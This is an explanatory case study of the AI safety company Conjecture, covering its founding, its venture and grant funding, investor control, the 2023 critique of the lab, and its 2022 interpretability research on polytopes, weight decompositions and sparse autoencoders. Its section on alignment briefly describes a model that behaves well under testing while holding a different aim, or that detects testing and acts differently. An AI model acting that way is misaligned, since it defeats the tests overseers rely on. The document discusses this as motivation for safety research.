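# Conjecture: from interpretability to cognitive emulation to advocacy, and what venture funding had to do with it

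## Conjecture, its founders and two ways to pay for safety research

Conjecture was an AI safety company in London. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in 2022 with money from venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and profit only if the shares become valuable. The company first studied the inner workings of existing AI models. It then turned to its own agenda, cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI from limited, human-like reasoning steps whose abilities people could know in advance, and it tried to sell products based on it. Leahy was chief executive until March 2026, when he announced that the project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans in almost all fields.

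Many groups doing comparable work in those years relied on philanthropic grants. Conjecture is therefore a useful case for studying whether a safety organisation's funding source affects what it works on, and for how long.

### The problem the company set out to solve

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to improve later ones. They can then generate longer passages by repeatedly adding the model's prediction to the text and running it again. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could translate, summarise and answer questions, although nobody had written rules for these tasks. Leahy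 has compared this kind of training to growing a program from data instead of writing it line by line, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a blog's digest of his interviews and essays. Developers can test what a language model does, but to find out why, they have only a long list of numbers to examine instead of the readable code of ordinary software.

This is a problem for alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what people want. A model that behaves well in every test may have the aim its developers intended, or it may have another aim that leads to the same behaviour under test but different behaviour elsewhere. More tests of the same sort will not distinguish the two cases. Some researchers hoped to do so with interpretability research, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. If it worked well enough, a researcher could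 check directly whether, for example, a model represents the fact that someone is testing it and acts differently as a result. This hope assumes that the inside of a network can be divided into parts a person can understand, and that people can do this for billions of parameters and not only for a handful. The word "scalable" in "scalable mechanistic interpretability" refers to the second assumption. AI Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* lists scalable mechanistic interpretability among the company's initial directions, together with new ways of thinking about language models and the history and philosophy of alignment.

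Conjecture later focused on control, which Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture: 2 Years*, defined as building systems that "do exactly the thing we tell them to do", within limits that people know beforehand. He treated control as a smaller problem within alignment, and as the one worth working on, since in his view nobody had a solution to the larger one. If a user gives a foolish or harmful order, a controlled system carries it out precisely, whereas an aligned system, as Leahy uses the term, would keep the user safe from it.

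It is hard to establish how early the founders thought in these terms. Conjecture's *Our Story*, an undated company page, says they had always believed control to be the core problem of advanced AI. But *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (Leahy, 2022), which introduced the company to other researchers, said "the ultimate problem of aligning superintelligence" would inform its work. The two statements can be reconciled, because "the control problem" is also an older name for alignment in general. Still, the launch announcement is better evidence of the company's plans in 2022, since a company's later account of what it always believed is weak evidence of what it planned at the time.

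### EleutherAI and the three founders

Leahy and Black faced the problem of paying for this research before Conjecture existed. In July 2020 they and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who organised on Discord and wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, whose parameters OpenAI kept private. They first released the Pile, more than 800 gigabytes of text for training language models, on 31 December 2020. The GPT-Neo models followed in March 2021, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J, with 6 billion, came out in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Conjecture describes the last two as the largest open-source language models of their time, though even GPT-NeoX-20B had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

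Almost no money changed hands in any of this. EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes EleutherAI as a decentralised collective of volunteer researchers, and Leahy held a day job for most of the period. The volunteers could not supply the computing power themselves, so Google lent time on its chips through a programme for researchers, and CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, provided the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B. The arrangement suited a project with a clear target that many people could work towards in their evenings, but it suited safety research less well. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy later said he founded Conjecture partly because a volunteer structure limited sustained safety research.

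The founders also wanted more control over what they released. EleutherAI's releases had divided safety researchers. They gave people outside the large laboratories models to study, and GPT-J became a common subject of published research on where a network stores facts. But critics argued that the group had done more to spread the ability to build language models than to make such models safe. Conjecture reversed the default, so that staff would publish findings or models only after a review had cleared them. Leahy presented this as a smaller change than it looked. He wrote that EleutherAI had never had a rule of releasing everything, and that the new policy was meant to make each release deliberate, since nobody can take information back.

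EleutherAI continued without its founders in central roles. In early 2023 it became a nonprofit research institute, with backing from companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, and announced that it would move towards interpretability and alignment. Conjecture was leaving interpretability at almost the same time. Both organisations had grown out of the same volunteer community, but Conjecture relied on investment and EleutherAI on donations. A single comparison between organisations with different staff and leaders proves very little, but it is consistent with the idea that the source of money mattered.

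Of the three founders, Leahy was the public face. He had a degree in computer science and about two years of professional experience in machine learning. As a student in 2019, he had tried to reproduce GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, while OpenAI was withholding the full version. He claimed success but later acknowledged that errors in his evaluation had hidden how much weaker his model was than OpenAI's. Black had been the technical lead of EleutherAI's effort to build larger models. Alfour had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. He was the only founder who had run a sizeable company, and none of the three had led a research laboratory.

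Accounts differ on when Conjecture began. The company gives March 2022 as its founding date and announced itself publicly on 8 April (Conjecture, 2022). Critics who reviewed it in 2023 put the start in late 2021 and counted four employees by then. Work probably began in late 2021 and the company formally opened in March 2022, though no source confirms this. The first ideas for cognitive emulation date from the late summer of 2022, about six months after the March date and closer to nine months after the earlier one.

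### What a grant buys and what a share buys

Leahy wrote in his announcement that the founders had considered several legal forms and thought a company that sold products would best serve their goals, because it would let them increase investment quickly and keep as much freedom as possible to expand alignment research. He added that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose sympathetic ones and to promise researchers years of security. The company had not yet chosen a product.

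Leahy's expectations about AI help explain his haste. Conjecture's founders generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, which holds that existing methods will keep producing more general abilities as developers add data and computing power, and they assumed AI would soon match people in every area. In a 2022 interview, Leahy gave this a substantial probability of happening within five years, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*. For someone who believes that, slow-growing funding is a serious problem, even if the funders are patient.

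A grant is money given for stated work over a stated period. The grantmaker receives the work, usually with a final report, but no ownership or repayment, and it considers the money well spent if the work was worth doing. Even failed research can meet that standard. If a group spends two years on an interpretability method, shows carefully that the method cannot work, and publishes the reasons, other researchers will know to avoid it, and a sensible grantmaker may well fund the group again.

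The same two years look quite different to a venture investor, who buys part of the company. If investors pay $10 million for a fifth of a new company, for example, they value the whole company at $50 million. Venture investors expect most of the companies they back to return little or nothing, so they look for a few that might repay them many times over. For them to get back ten times what they paid in this example, the company must come to be worth $500 million, or more if it sells further shares and their fraction shrinks. Carefully showing that a method fails does nothing to raise the company's value, and successful safety research raises it only if somebody will pay for the results.

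An organisation that holds $10 million and spends $5 million a year has a runway of two years, meaning it can operate for two years before the money runs out. Grants and venture funding last for similar periods, typically one to three years for a grant and a year and a half or two for a venture round. They differ more in what the organisation must show when it needs more money. Grantmakers ask whether the research was good and whether the next piece looks promising, and often employ specialists to judge. New investors ask about customers, revenue and growth. A company with none of these needs a convincing account of how it will get them, some months before its money runs out.

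In a company's early months, selling shares can leave researchers with more freedom than taking a grant. A grant is usually tied to a proposal, and a group that wants to do something else has to go back and ask. Investors in a very young company are mostly backing the people and expect the plan to change. Founders who keep a majority of the votes can also overrule their investors. But those votes only give them control over money the company already has. Nobody has to buy shares in the next round, so one would expect commercial pressure when the company needs to raise more money.

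The difference between investors and grantmakers is not always sharp. Some investors buy shares in a safety company because they care about safety, and will accept a poor return. Grantmakers have favourite theories and changing priorities, and a group that depends on one grantmaker has reason to tailor its proposals to them. Groups similar to Conjecture used both kinds of funding. Leahy called Conjecture closest in spirit to Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by grants, and saw much overlap in research with Anthropic, a company funded by investors.

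People in the field worried about depending on one grantmaker. Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety throughout Conjecture's active years. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when Conjecture had only months left. A small number of its staff could decide which lines of research grew, and a group they turned down had few other places to ask for a comparable sum. The realistic alternative to Conjecture's investors was therefore largely Open Philanthropy, so any comparison with venture funding has to use the organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

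### The company's stages

Much of the chronology rests on Leahy's own account. The main source for the middle years is his anniversary essay on how cognitive emulation took shape. He wrote it when the company was looking for business partners and had good reason to describe steady progress. The date of the published proposal is firmer, since Longterm Wiki reproduces the company's research page, where it is dated 25 February 2023. For the turn to a product in 2025, *Lessons from Connor Leahy* gives only a second-hand summary of the retrospective Leahy published at the end.

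| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| March–April 2022 | The company opens and begins research on interpretability and language models |
| Late summer 2022 | The first ideas for cognitive emulation take shape |
| February 2023 | Leahy and Alfour publish cognitive emulation as the new main direction |
| Early 2023 | The company releases its first product, the transcription tool Verbalize |
| Autumn 2023 | Leahy campaigns with ControlAI around the first AI Safety Summit |
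| February 2024 | The company, now 20 people, commits fully to cognitive emulation and reports its first enterprise customers |
| December 2024 | The company publishes a roadmap for "cognitive software" |
| 2025 | The company turns to a new product |
| March 2026 | Leahy announces the end of the project and joins ControlAI |

There are two existing explanations for these turns. Leahy said in 2024 that the company reached cognitive emulation "after many months of dead ends", meaning that its earlier research ideas failed and it found a better one. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* attributes the 2025 change in the company's safety agenda to funding constraints and commercial competition. Both could be right, since they explain different turns. But grant-funded groups also hit dead ends and run short of money, so a change of course at a venture-funded company does not by itself show that venture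 funding caused it. Did venture money make these turns happen earlier than they would have with grants, or did it change their direction?

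## Who invested in Conjecture and on what terms

Leahy named seven backers, and said there were others, when he introduced the company in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. Nat Friedman had been chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub. Patrick and John Collison had founded the payments company Stripe, and Daniel Gross had co-founded a start-up accelerator. Andrej Karpathy was a former OpenAI researcher. Arthur Breitman had co-founded the cryptocurrency Tezos, for which Alfour's previous firm developed software, and Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

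Leahy called this venture capital backing, but all seven are individuals, though some may have invested through their own funds. People investing their own money are freer to accept a poor return than managers investing other people's, so the names alone do not show how hard these investors would press for profit. By 2023, people who had spoken to the company's staff or investors disagreed about this.

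### Why the founders went to investors first

adamShimi (2022), in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, invited other researchers to question the company over the weekend of 9 and 10 April. The name is the forum handle of Adam Shimi, who was to run Conjecture's incubator for new alignment researchers. Ethan Perez, who works on the safety of language models, asked why the company wanted products at all. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, seemed to have plenty to give. Products take a lot of work to build and maintain, and he thought profitable ones were especially likely to speed up competition between AI developers.

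Leahy answered that the founders had wanted an eight-digit sum, at least $10 million, and quickly. Grantmakers at the time mostly gave small and medium-sized grants and were wary of unproven teams with unusual ideas. He also said the grantmakers had imposed more hurdles and conditions than the Silicon Valley investors, which had surprised some of his colleagues. The founders might have chosen differently, he said, if advanced AI had been further away or the investors more demanding. If Open Philanthropy and FTX offered $200 million a year for alignment research, he said, "this would of course change our strategy".

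His ambitions help explain the sums. He wanted to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each working on a separate approach to alignment. No grantmaker was offering a new group anything close to that much money.

Leahy planned to sell subscription software built on the company's own language models. A team largely separate from the researchers would build it, so he expected little competition between the two for staff. He also expected products to be easy to find, because AI was advancing so fast that many companies could make large profits. When another reader, Evan Murphy, asked how soon investors would require a profit, Leahy replied that they were looking for "progress" more than profitability. The company would spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, then test several prototypes.

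This plan depended heavily on products being easy. Having separate teams can protect researchers from being moved to product work, but both teams were paid from the same funds. If the products failed to sell and no new investor appeared, the researchers would run out of money along with everyone else.

### How much the company raised

The usual figure for Conjecture's funding, roughly $10 million in 2022, comes from two anonymous critics. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), they wrote that most of it was commercial investment. They also mentioned at least $10 million in the company's "last round", which suggests an earlier one, and said it might have raised more since. The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists two seed rounds (early sales of shares) of $10 million each, in February and October 2022, but gives no source. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Total Funding Raised* lists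 $25 million by December 2022, but the wiki's own check rated that figure unverifiable because the page cited for it was about the company's technology and contained no financial information.

The company's UK accounts are a better guide. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd* summarises the London company's official filings, with figures for the end of 2024 and the change from a year earlier. Subtracting the changes gives the figures for the end of 2023.

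| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total assets | £8.9 million | £4.3 million |
| Total liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Net assets | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |
| Employees | 25 | 21 |

At the end of 2023, the company had nearly $10 million in the bank at the exchange rate of the time. It had been paying staff for almost two years, and by then employed 25 people. It could hardly have paid them and still had that much left on $10 million of funding, unless it had large revenues from products that were barely on the market.

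The liabilities suggest how much more it had received. The London company owed £21.1 million, or about $27 million, far more than a firm of 25 people would be likely to owe its suppliers. Investors' money probably reached it as debt. Young companies often take an investment first as a loan or advance that turns into shares later. Alternatively, investors may have bought shares in a parent company, which then lent the money to its London subsidiary.

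Almost all of this debt disappeared in 2024. The company cannot have repaid it from its own resources, because its total assets fell by only £4.6 million. The creditors most likely exchanged the debt for shares or cancelled it, in which case the company lost roughly £4.6 million that year.

If this reading is right, investors had put in about $25 million by the end of 2023, and the wiki's total may be roughly correct even though its citation does not support it. But Endole does not identify the creditors, and some of the debt could have been for something else, such as computing power. Based on the accounts, investors had very likely put in more than $10 million by then. The exact sum, the number of rounds and their dates are unconfirmed.

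### Who held the votes, and how long the money would last

The founders said at the launch that they held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and meant to keep both indefinitely. One reply to readers, evidently by Leahy, added that he held the only board seat and would have a triple vote if the board ever grew. The founders also said they would never willingly give up control, even if the company one day went public, and that the investors knew this. When a reader asked whether shareholders could sue if the company acted against their financial interests, the answer covered only votes.

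Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The critics estimated in 2023 that venture capitalists owned about a third of Conjecture. By the founders' account, these investors could not have replaced the board or ordered the company to drop its safety research, even if all of them had wanted to. Investors can negotiate other rights, such as a veto over the sale of new shares, but the company's public statements do not mention any.

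The official filings are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Black resigned as a director of the London company on 20 December 2023. Endole lists Leahy as the company's sole director and the person who controls it, and it lists only one shareholder. The outside investors therefore evidently held their stakes elsewhere, probably in a parent company, and the voting rules there would be the ones that mattered. The founders' statements are still the main evidence for who could outvote whom.

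Votes could not produce more money, however. Suppose a hypothetical company has $10 million and 22 staff, each costing $200,000 a year including salary, office space and computing. It spends $4.4 million a year, so its money lasts about 27 months. If raising more takes six months, the founders have to start after about 21 months, with something to show new investors. If they hire another 22 people at the beginning, the money lasts less than 14 months, and they have to start raising more after seven or eight. Rapid growth therefore gives outside investors influence sooner.

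Conjecture's actual costs seem to have been higher by 2024. Its cash fell by £4.8 million that year while it employed 21 to 25 people, or a little over £200,000 (more than $250,000) per person. At that rate, the £2.9 million left at the end of the year would have lasted about seven months. The company was still operating after that, so it must have earned or raised more money, or spent less.

### Grantmakers and the collapse of FTX

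Conjecture tried to raise money from effective altruist funders in its first year. Its staff spent a month in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022, meeting researchers and grantmakers. Three or four regularly worked from the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace used by people in the field, and about eleven did on one day. They also hosted a party for about 200 guests, mostly safety researchers, after an effective altruism conference.

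*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that Conjecture was trying to raise a series B, usually a later and larger round of investment, from investors sympathetic to effective altruism. With that money it would have become an alignment research organisation. The round largely failed, and the company turned back towards venture capitalists. Conjecture's reply confirms that in August 2022 it discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund, and about fifteen regrantors, people who could recommend grants on a fund's behalf. The reply does not give the sum Conjecture asked for or the result.

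If the critics have the sequence right, pressure from investors doesn't fully explain Conjecture's move towards products. The founders had tried to reduce their need for commercial money, and philanthropic funders had mostly declined to replace it. Leahy's remark about $200 million a year fits this, since he had said openly in April that enough philanthropic money would change the plan.

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Conjecture lost an investor who might have bought more shares and a philanthropic fund that already knew its plans in detail. Other safety groups that had counted on FTX money soon approached the same remaining funders. It is unclear how much the bankruptcy hurt Conjecture, because the series B may have failed before November. The critics attributed the company's slower growth in 2023 mainly to a lack of money for its expansion plans and did not mention the bankruptcy.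 It is also unconfirmed how much Bankman-Fried invested and whether FTX's administrators tried to recover any of it.

Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture two grants, both for MATS, a training programme that offers newcomers to alignment research a seminar, mentors and time for their own project. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records $457,380 in October 2022 for Conjecture to provide Open Philanthropy's grantees with office space and operations support during the London extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley. Its *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records a further $245,000 in April 2023 for the next cohort. The two grants total $702,380, about 7 per cent of the $10 million that the critics reported, and their stated purpose did not include Conjecture's own research.

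The arrangement made Conjecture a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that handles money and legal matters for a project without a suitable legal entity of its own. It did the same for ARENA, another training programme. The critics thought both programmes were probably useful but worried that people who hoped to join them would hesitate to criticise Conjecture.

Evidence for other grants is weaker. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program* lists what appears to be an Open Philanthropy grant of $223,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp in June 2025. It also lists a grant for cognitive emulation under the name ARIA, presumably Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. If that grant is genuine, public money paid for part of the company's main agenda. The size of the grant is unconfirmed, as is any support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of AI safety.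 The critics wrote only that when effective altruist funders did give money, it was much less than Conjecture had first asked for.

### The critics' case and the company's reply

The two critics published their criticism in June 2023. One was a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They withheld their names because they thought signing would harm them professionally. They thought Conjecture's research was weak, and much of the rest of their criticism concerned money.

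The critics saw no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. To their knowledge, many of the investors had little interest in alignment, so Conjecture would have to show a path to profit before it could raise more. They argued that if it then found a good product, a competitor could copy it and build a better version on a more powerful model. Conjecture would have to train a similarly powerful model, adding to the race it wanted to slow, or rent one from a leading laboratory, helping to fund that laboratory's work. The critics acknowledged that some products might avoid this problem, for example by being hard to copy, but did not think Verbalize, the company's transcription tool, was one of them.

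The critics proposed "springing governance", under which the voting shares would pass to independent advisers if a trigger occurred, such as signs that human-level AI was close, while investors kept their financial stakes. Conjecture was an ordinary company controlled by its founders, whereas a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic reportedly had a committee of outsiders with power over its board. One weakness in the founders' guarantee was that, although their votes protected the research from investors, nothing comparable stopped the founders themselves from deciding that the company needed a different product or line of research. Leahy had more or less conceded this in adamShimi's question session, saying that there was no reliable way to bind himself to humanity's interests and that he could only point to his past conduct and promise to stay in control.

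The critics also thought the company had grown too fast, from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22. They estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. They argued that start-ups usually stay small until they know what customers want, and that a research group should do the same until it has a promising agenda. A larger staff makes it harder to abandon a project, since more people have a reason to defend it. They recommended a freeze on junior hiring. They also compared Conjecture unfavourably with Redwood Research, which had received similar funding and also hired mainly people without previous machine learning research experience. The comparison is useful because the funding was similar, but it depends on the critics' judgement of both groups' research.

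The critics' most serious charge was that investors and safety researchers heard different accounts of the company. An experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that Conjecture's main focus was safety, but that he would tell investors it was very interested in products. In a later comment, the critics said that their sources, whom they did not name, had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations.

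A commenter who had asked current and former staff disputed this. His understanding was that the company had chosen investors who understood its aim of preventing catastrophe. Another commenter replied that one should assume venture investors want profit unless there is good evidence otherwise. The two accounts could both be true, since a company can care mostly about safety and still be very interested in products. Investors could also have read in the public launch announcement that alignment research was the company's main purpose and that it had not yet chosen a product. The emphasis in private meetings remains in dispute, and nobody has published a record of those meetings.

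Conjecture's leaders called the piece "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it line by line. They objected that it criticised strategies they had already dropped and cited private conversations too vaguely to answer. They also claimed that most of it came from their confidential discussions with the FTX Future Fund and its regrantors. They thought these discussions had put the company under closer scrutiny than almost any other safety organisation, and offered to publish them if the others involved agreed. They accepted that their research output had been weak. The critics replied that more than 90 per cent of their material was public or their own opinion. They softened the tone and removed a reference to one conversation and some details of the company's growth plans, but kept their conclusions.

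The reply contains no plan for balancing profit and safety, and does not address the claim about what investors had heard. In it, Conjecture's leaders wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because the market or investors were forcing them. That may be true of laboratories whose aims attract all the money they need. But according to the critics, Conjecture was by then growing more slowly than it wanted because it could not raise enough.

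## What the interpretability research did and found

Conjecture's main technical results on the inside of neural networks come from three pieces of work in 2022, all of which deal with the problem that many neurons respond to more than one recognisable thing. A network consists of layers of neurons, units that each take a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and pass on a result. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make it hard to understand a network by reading it neuron by neuron.

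The leading explanation in 2022 was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature is some property of the input, such as the presence of a dog. A direction is a fixed proportion between activations. In a layer of two neurons, the network might represent a feature by making the first neuron twice as active as the second. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2022 that superposition occurs in very small networks trained on artificial data. If it also occurs in language models, researchers need either a way to recover the overlapping directions or a different unit of analysis. Conjecture tried both approaches within a few months.

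### Regions instead of directions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed a different unit of analysis. The paper had eleven authors, including all three founders. The argument starts from ReLU, a rule used in many networks, under which a neuron outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore on or off, and its switching point divides the space of possible inputs in two. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network applies one map, f(x) = Wx + b, which multiplies the input by fixed weights W and adds constants b. When the input crosses a boundary, a neuron switches, and W and b change.

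For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Neuron A outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Neuron B outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is A + 2B. The lines where the neurons switch on divide the input space into four regions, each with its own formula for the output.

| Neurons on | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|
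| Neither | 00 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| B only | 01 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Both | 11 | 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 |

The input (0.4, 0.2) turns on only B, and the output is 0.4. Doubling the input to (0.8, 0.4) also turns on A, and the output is 1.0. If direction alone carried the meaning, the output would be 0.8, because doubling the input doesn't change its direction. Something similar happens in large networks. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in a hidden layer, the classifier changed its answer to cheetah.

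In many dimensions, the regions are flat-sided shapes called polytopes. Each has a code like those in the table, with one digit for every neuron. The codes of two neighbouring polytopes differ in a single digit, so the network usually treats inputs in them almost identically. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes. Other researchers had described the geometry in 2010, and had used the codes to sort a small network's responses in 2015. Black and colleagues wanted to use the geometry to explain what much larger networks had learned.

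They tested this on InceptionV1 and on the language model GPT-2. If they were right, a polysemantic direction should pass through several regions that each have one meaning. They used a clustering algorithm to group similar activations, and most of the groups had a single theme, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Grouping by the codes alone also produced groups with a single theme, including one for decimal points in numbers and another for references to figures and tables. This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because the researchers expected any method that groups nearby activations to give such results. They also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 with a standard technique, and most of these had a single meaning too, which favours the older view.

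The next experiment tested a more specific prediction, that a trained network would place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For pairs of images, the authors counted the neurons that were on for one image and off for the other, and divided the count by the distance between the activations. Boundaries were denser between classes in the trained network, but not in an untrained one. The difference was very unlikely to be chance (p was about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but that is little evidence that it was large enough to be useful. It was small, though it grew towards the network's output.

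The researchers also predicted that when they scaled an activation up or down, the classifier's answer would change where boundaries were dense. The results only partly supported this: they found a dense shell of boundaries roughly halfway between the original activation and zero, but when they scaled activations up, the answer often changed in places with few boundaries. At best, the boundaries marked the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

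Black and colleagues wrote that they were not sure the benefits of using polytopes outweighed the drawbacks. Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues had not found a way to use polytopes to break a network into parts that researchers could understand separately and then put together. They also did not know how to extend the approach to attention, the mechanism that moves information between words in a language model. Many language models also use neurons that switch on gradually, which blurs the boundaries between polytopes.

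### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Later in 2022, Conjecture's researchers returned to directions and looked for them in a model's weights, the parameters by which each layer multiplies its input, which are arranged in tables called matrices. A singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions the matrix reads from, and the columns of U are the directions it writes to. The singular values, on the diagonal of S, show how much the matrix stretches each direction it reads from. For example, a matrix that triples one direction and leaves another unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1. The researchers reasoned that the directions with the largest singular values were a good place to look for features, because the matrix has the most effect there. They could search these directions without running the model on any text.

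The researchers translated the singular directions, which are lists of numbers, into words. At its final step, a language model of this kind converts an internal list of numbers into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers applied this step to the singular directions and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. In one attention head near the end of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, one direction gave words about writing, and others gave words about recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, the two ends of a single direction gave words for fire and words for ice. Matrices of random numbers gave no themes, so the procedure alone was not creating them.

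The researchers reported that about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions were highly interpretable in the model's later layers. For a more systematic count, they labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from one type of matrix in each of the 24 layers, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens shared a theme, and rejected it if it mixed clear themes or had only a vague one. The share they accepted rose with depth, and in the first few layers most directions had no clear meaning. The strongest direction in a matrix was usually a list of very common or very rare tokens.

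They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions in each layer of three sizes of GPT-2. They used one prompt to ask for a common theme and another to ask whether the proposed theme made sense, and counted a direction only if it passed both. The counts were noisy but again tended to rise with depth. In the hand labels, weaker directions had been harder to interpret. GPT-3's labels did not reproduce this pattern, which the researchers called a major inconsistency. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for unrelated words, which the second prompt only partly corrected.

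The percentages are rough, because the people who devised the method also did the labelling, and they noted that their labels were often debatable. Applying the same decomposition to a table of how often words occur in documents also produces themed clusters, with no neural network involved, so the clusters in GPT-2 might partly reflect which words tend to appear together rather than how the model processes them. An editing experiment gave more direct evidence. Deleting a direction from the weights changed the model's scores for the related words much more than its scores for other words. Changing the text the model produced was harder, apparently because other layers did similar work.

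The method is also limited because it can find at most as many directions as the matrix has dimensions, all at right angles to one another. If superposition is correct, features outnumber dimensions and overlap, so the decomposition must miss many of them or blend them together. The method was also in tension with the polytope paper, which had argued that fixed directions could give only a partial explanation. When a reader pointed this out, the researchers replied that they were not committed to either view and were trying several.

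### Finding more features than dimensions

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge addressed superposition directly in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Suppose a network stores 512 features in a layer with 256 activations. Recovering the features means solving for 512 unknowns with 256 equations, which generally has infinitely many solutions. But if only a handful of features are active at once, the solution that uses the fewest features is often the right one.

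A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction means one thing. It takes a list x of h activations and computes c = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), a list of J coefficients that says how much of each dictionary direction to use. It then adds the directions together in those amounts, which gives the reconstruction Dc, where D is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the loss

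L = (1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) Σ|cⱼ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, with α setting the strength of the penalty. Reducing a coefficient by a given amount lowers the penalty equally whether the coefficient is large or small, so training pushes many coefficients all the way to zero. A penalty on squared coefficients would tend to leave many of them small but nonzero.

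Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers first built artificial data whose features they knew. For the features, they chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point combined about five of them on average, with strengths between 0 and 1. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and certain features more likely to occur together. They gave the autoencoder only the combined data points.

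To measure recovery, they found the learned direction closest to each true direction and recorded the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The mean max cosine similarity is the average of these cosines over all the true directions. For example, if the best matches for three true directions score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the mean max cosine similarity is 0.78.

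The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This worked with dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true set, though larger dictionaries needed a higher α. The result mildly surprised the researchers, because an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well with the wrong directions, as this one did when α was too low.

The researchers then trained a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text and applied autoencoders to its activations, with dictionaries of up to 102,400 directions. They had no list of true features to check against, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes with each other. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should agree, and wrong ones are unlikely to, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways. On the artificial data, this test picked out the right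 settings. On the language model, the agreement never rose above about 0.4, so the experiment gave little reason to think the autoencoders had found the model's real features.

Even the largest dictionary had no unused directions. The researchers took this as very weak evidence that the model held more than 100,000 features in an internal state of 256 dimensions, or over 400 per dimension. They wrote that if this was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models. One author, evidently Sharkey, later reviewed the post and regretted giving the number, because many readers had taken it too seriously. He strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained.

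He also regretted dividing the penalty on the coefficients by J, the size of the dictionary. This shrinks the penalty on each coefficient as the dictionary grows, which made good settings harder to find. He added that the penalty itself tends to make an autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active, even when it has found the right ones. A reader replied with an example in which a single feature has a true value of 2 and the loss is (2 − c)² + |c|. The loss is lowest when c is 1.5.

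The result on artificial data has held up. In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced it and released the code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. It also mentioned two other replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

### Conjecture's verdict and the critics'

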